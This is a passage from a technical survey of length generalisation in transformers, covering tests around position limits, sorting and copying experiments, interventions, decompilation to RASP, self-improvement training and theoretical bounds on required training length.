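| Interventions on attention or hidden states | same mechanism at every length | same mechanism up to the limit | mechanism weakens past the training length |

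The first three tests show whether a limit comes from the design or the data. The others help explain failures and can reveal when a success depends on easy strings.

### Testing around the position limit

A model with learned vectors must fail above the limit because it has no vector for the next ID, so only its result just below the limit is informative. Value rotation makes a better test because the model can still run above its limit. Its performance collapses just past 5,005, as expected if it learned a rule that works only up to the limit.

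Raising the limit requires retraining on the same strings with more position IDs or longer encoding periods. In the position-coupling series, models trained on 10, 20 and 30 digits reached 70, 135 and 200 digits respectively, and only those trained on 30 reached the limit set by the IDs. Extra IDs might therefore have helped those models, but probably not the ones trained on 10 or 20, whose reach grew with training length, as it would if they had learned a wider range of lengths rather than a general rule.

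If the reach doesn't grow, the experimenter should train for longer before concluding that the model has only a practised range, because a higher limit leaves less training for each vector. Value rotation largely avoids this problem. Adding a head with a fifth period, without lengthening the training strings, would directly test whether the reach follows the limit.

### Varying the training length

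One test is to train models at several training lengths, with several seeds each, and plot the longest length each model copies reliably against its training length. If the models have learned a general rule that fails only beyond some fixed limit, the line is flat once the training strings are long enough for them to learn the rule. If they have only learned to copy over the range of lengths they practised, the line rises. Longer strings contain more tokens, so it helps to repeat the comparison with the total number of training tokens held constant.

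The longest test length has to be well above the longest length a model handles reliably. In the counting task of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, models with training lengths of 60 or more were nearly perfect up to 150, where testing stopped. A plot of the longest reliable length against training length therefore goes flat at 150, even if longer tests would have shown it still growing.

### Repeated strings and other rare inputs

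Inputs that are rare at the training length, such as random strings with repeated stretches, can be common at greater lengths. It is therefore worth building short examples of these inputs and testing the model on them. If the model fails on these, its failure on longer strings may have little to do with length.

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found a clear case of this in sorting. Their two-layer NoPE models mostly trained on lists of 16 different whole numbers, which they had to write out in ascending order. All the models reached perfect accuracy at that length. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained model. Some models still sorted perfectly, while the others got almost every list wrong. All the models were trained on the same data in the same order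 and differed only in their initial weights.

The models that needed both attention layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly. Those that used only one layer did not, and they also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116 in a random order. With numbers up to 512, neighbours in a sorted list are about 30 apart on average when the list has 16 numbers, and about 2 apart when it has 256. Longer lists therefore have smaller gaps, which the one-layer solution had never learned to handle reliably.

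Testing only on 16 random numbers would have missed the difference. A short list of consecutive numbers shows it without a change in length, just as a short repeated string shows when a copying model relies on content.

### Shifting the position IDs

Shifting the position IDs separates the effect of a new position from that of a new length. Giving a model a 20-letter string whose IDs start at 400 tests whether its rule works at any position. Training it on short strings with random starting IDs, then testing it on longer ones, rules out untrained position vectors as the cause of failure. Neither test is informative for a purely relative encoding.

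Liu and colleagues used random position shifts in training for two tasks, parity and checking nested brackets. The shifts covered every position in the longer tests and improved accuracy on them, but not to 100%. Removing the positional encoding gave similar results. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, scored 100% on the same tests, as did the transformer that wrote out intermediate states.

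Another of their experiments helps explain the remaining errors. They kept parity strings at the training length of 100 and changed only the share of ones. In training, each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so about 95% of strings contained between 40 and 60 ones. Accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from half, even though the length and positions were familiar. This fits the earlier explanation that the model counts the ones and fails on unfamiliar counts, a failure that shifted IDs cannot prevent.

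In copying, the quantity to check is the offset. An experimenter can vary it while keeping the input length fixed, as in the delay experiments described earlier.

### Interventions and circuit studies

Accuracy alone cannot identify the method a model uses, since different methods can give the same outputs. An intervention tests for a particular method by changing something inside the model to see whether the output changes as it would if the model used that method. For example, if a copying model seems to match positions, replacing the part of an output token's vector that encodes its index should make the model copy from the position that matches the new index. If this works at lengths 50, 500 and 5,000, the model uses the same mechanism at all three. In a model that fails beyond its training length, forcing attention onto the correct source token can also show whether finding that token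 was the obstacle.

Gatmiry and colleagues ran a similar test on their sorting models. They forced the first attention layer to attend to a number of their choice, and recorded which number the second layer then attended to in order to find the next number in the sorted list. With 250 as the current number, the second layer usually attended to something between 250 and the chosen number, and rarely to anything larger. The first layer thus seems to supply an upper bound that narrows the search. However, very large choices no longer changed the result much, and the pattern did not hold for choices very close to the current number.

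For copying, the most direct evidence comes from Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They developed a way to turn a trained transformer back into a program:

1. They rewrite the whole model as an equivalent program in a variant of RASP. This program is far too long to read, because it lists every path that information can take through the layers.
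2. They remove the parts that have almost no effect on the model's output.
3. Where possible, they replace learned matrices with simple operations, such as "find the same token" or "look one place back".
4. They accept the result if it gives exactly the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

The method often produced a short, readable program for small models that generalised to longer inputs. One of these programs copied the input using an induction head. The method failed on models that did not generalise, which suggests that they use more complicated computations.

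The method's failures to find a program are weaker evidence than its successes. Its first step treats a rescaling operation in each layer as linear, and this approximation works better for models that generalise than for those that don't. The method could also miss a program that exists. Even an accepted program may differ from the model on one input in ten, and those could be the rare inputs that matter most at greater lengths.

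### Extending the range with a model's own answers

A practised range can grow without anyone supplying longer answers. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, began with a six-layer NoPE model that had trained on 2 million correct copies of strings of 1 to 10 digits. They then repeated three steps:

1. Give the model 50,000 new strings that are one digit longer than the longest so far.
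2. Add its answers to the training data, without checking them.
3. Train on the combined data for another 500 steps.

After about 100 rounds, the model copied strings of more than 120 digits perfectly. The same procedure extended reversed addition from 16 digits to 100. It works because a model that is reliable up to one length is usually still correct on inputs one digit longer.

The model learned to copy strings 12 times the original training length. By the end, however, it had trained on its own copies of strings of about 110 digits, so it had practised nearly all the lengths at which it succeeded. The margin beyond its current training length did grow, roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, but it grew as the practised range widened. Lee and colleagues used the larger margin to add several lengths per round and so needed fewer rounds, though choosing those lengths required test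 scores that would not normally be available.

The strings were random digits, which makes it hard to infer how the model copied them. By the earlier bound on repeats, a model that compared only the last seven digits could copy more than 99.8% of random 120-digit strings. Testing the final model on strings that contain repeated sequences would show whether it had also learned to match positions.

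Training on unchecked answers can also make each model worse than the last if too many answers are wrong, and accuracy then collapses after a few rounds. This happened with addition in the usual digit order. Incorrect answers tended to be too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers noticeably shorter than the longest ones in the same batch. With this filter, training on up to 10 digits led to more than 98% accuracy at up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

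### Borrowing length from a related task

The practised range of one task can also extend another. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained six-layer RoPE models on pairs or small groups of tasks, keeping the main task short:

| Main task (training length) | Longer related task (training length) |
|---|---|
| copying (16) | finding what followed earlier occurrences of a short string (32) |
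| reversal with upper and lower case swapped (16) | reversal alone and case swapping alone (32) |
| reversed addition (16) | addition without carries, and marking the carries (32) |

Models trained only on the main task failed at lengths above 16, while the better runs that also trained on the longer tasks did well up to about 32. In the addition experiment, accuracy beyond 32 stayed low. Results varied widely across the five seeds, and accuracy between 17 and 32 also fluctuated during training.

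Copying did not improve when the longer task was reversal, even though the model had trained on strings of 32 symbols, nor did addition improve when the longer task was copying the first number. The longer task seems to help only if it uses the same steps, such as looking up an earlier match and returning what follows. RoPE gave better transfer than NoPE, the opposite of their usual ranking on longer inputs.

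Cai and colleagues checked whether the tasks shared parts of the model by replacing the output of one attention head at a time with its average and measuring how much accuracy fell on each task. At points in training where the main task generalised well, the two tasks mostly depended on the same heads. An unrelated pair of tasks showed no such connection. This correlation across stages of training doesn't prove that sharing heads causes the transfer.

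The experiment complicates the idea of a training length because a model can practise the steps of copying at length 32 even when every string it has copied is at most 16 symbols long. Pretraining could provide the same kind of practice on a much larger scale. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of a small pretrained language model on reversed addition. The later versions generalised to longer sums, and the model was already good at copying strings longer than those in the fine-tuning data. The longest string in a pretrained model's fine-tuning data is therefore only a lower bound on the longest length it has practised, so a high ratio of test length to fine-tuning length is weak evidence that it has learned a general rule.

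### How long the training strings have to be

The theorem of Huang, Yang and colleagues guarantees success on tasks with a C-RASP program once the training strings are long enough, but it does not specify the length required. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derive bounds on this length for idealised models with one or two layers.

The proof replaces long strings with short ones. For example, if a model only needs the proportion of 1s in its input, a string with 600 ones and 400 zeros has nearly the same effect as one with 6 ones and 4 zeros. If every long string has a short substitute that works for both the learned model and the correct one, and the two models agree on all short strings, they must nearly agree on all long ones. Arbitrary strings have no such substitutes in a copying task, because every symbol of the source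 matters.

For one layer, a sufficient training length is, up to a constant factor,

```
the larger of   2^(p/γ)   and   L² × Δ⁷ × S⁶ × τ² / ε²
```

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between different attention scores, L a measure of the size of the weights, Δ the period of the position vectors, S the number of different tokens, τ the greatest distance at which relative position matters, and ε the tolerated error. Doubling the period multiplies the second expression by 128. The formula gives an upper bound, so shorter strings may well be enough.

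Izzo and colleagues tested the direction of these effects experimentally. On simple averaging tasks, the error of trained models levelled off as the test strings grew longer. It settled at a lower value after training on longer strings, and at a higher value when the task had a longer period. The error of two-layer models also levelled off on a version of the induction task, where larger alphabets and longer matches raised it. A rule that is approximately right and applies at any length should produce an error that levels off, although its exact-match accuracy on copying would still fall with length.

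Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, consider a learner with unlimited computing time that tries all possible rules, starting with the simplest, and picks the first that is right on every string up to length N. If a finite automaton with c states can perform the task, N = 2c − 2 is enough, because two different automata of that size always disagree on some string of at most that length. Parity needs two states, so strings of up to two symbols would be enough. Transformers fail on parity even after training on far longer strings, so this learner has little in common with ordinary training.

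For one-layer C-RASP programs, Chen and colleagues prove that N grows at most with the square of the largest number in the program. They also have a bound for some two-layer programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no computable bound covers all of C-RASP, even with only two layers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a formula could give, for any program size, a length by which any two different programs of that size must have disagreed.
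2. Compare a program with one that rejects every string. If the program accepts anything at all, it must accept some string up to that length.
3. Trying all strings up to that length would then settle whether the program ever accepts anything.
4. But for any equation in whole numbers, such as x × y = z + 7, one can write a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve the equation.
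5. The procedure would therefore decide whether any such equation has a solution, and mathematicians proved long ago that no procedure can do this.

In the worst case, the necessary training length grows faster than any computable function of program size, though the length for a particular simple task may be short. For transformers with fixed precision, a computable bound exists, but it is exponential in program size, and some programs need a string of that length.

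The theorem affects testing as well as training. If a model fails after training on strings of length 50, no general formula can rule out success after training on strings of length 5,000. There is also no general formula for a test length at which a model that has made no mistakes so far is guaranteed to make none on longer strings.

The number of training strings matters too. For any fixed k, a C-RASP program can compute the parity of strings with at most k a's, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalise to longer strings on this task. In experiments they fail to, even at values such as k = 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. By its bound, the task may need a number of training strings that grows exponentially with k, whereas checking for more than k a's needs far fewer. A failure to generalise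 can therefore mean that the model was trained on too few strings.

Their proof also gives a reason to include repetitive strings. If two fixed-precision programs differ at all, they differ on some string that may be very long but has a short compressed description, such as "a 1,000 times, then b". *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) similarly finds that making training strings longer can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. Both results suggest that a few long, highly structured strings may be more useful than many short random ones. They don't establish this for copying, which is outside the class of tasks they cover.

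### Short programs or matched patterns

As described earlier, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues propose that training transformers on data like this favours short RASP-L programs. By their account, Dziri and colleagues (2023) hold instead that transformers solve problems by "analogical pattern matching" and therefore cannot acquire systematic problem-solving skills. If so, transformers should succeed less often as test problems become less like those in training.

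For copying, the contrast between matching patterns and following a general rule is less sharp than it sounds. An induction head matches patterns within the prompt, and a short program describes exactly what it does. It can copy a random string that resembles nothing in the training set. Dziri and colleagues mean something closer to matching against remembered training problems.

The programs that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues recovered are the best evidence for the first view, since they come from inside trained models. C-RASP's good record in predicting which tasks generalise also supports it. The sorting models count against the idea that simplicity alone determines which solution a model learns. The same training data produced two solutions, and the one with fewer attention layers generalised worse. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained similar models to find the smallest number in a list,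 the solution with one attention layer instead did better on longer lists. These results don't refute the proposal, because the number of layers is not a measure of program length. But they show that the solution a model learns can depend on its initial weights, and a rule about the shortest program cannot predict that.

Some models copy well up to the length of a related task but improve little beyond it, and some fail at parity on unusual counts. These results look more like skill within a familiar range than a general rule. But it is too strong to conclude that transformers cannot learn systematic rules, because small models with 2D-RoPE copied strings 1,000 times longer than those in training, and models with value rotation failed where calculations from their rotation periods predicted.

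A single model can also memorise some answers and apply a general rule to the rest. Lee and colleagues' self-improving models memorised some of their own wrong answers and got worse at those sums with further training, but they still went on to add longer numbers correctly. They seem to have stored the errors as exceptions to a rule they applied everywhere else.

The evidence for programs is weakest for position matching. Decompilation recovered a copying program that uses an induction lookup, and the method applies only to models with absolute positional encodings. Guo and colleagues infer from accuracy that their models use the remainders, but they did not trace the remainders inside the network. Changing the remainders at one position and checking whether the copy moves to the predicted place would test this directly.
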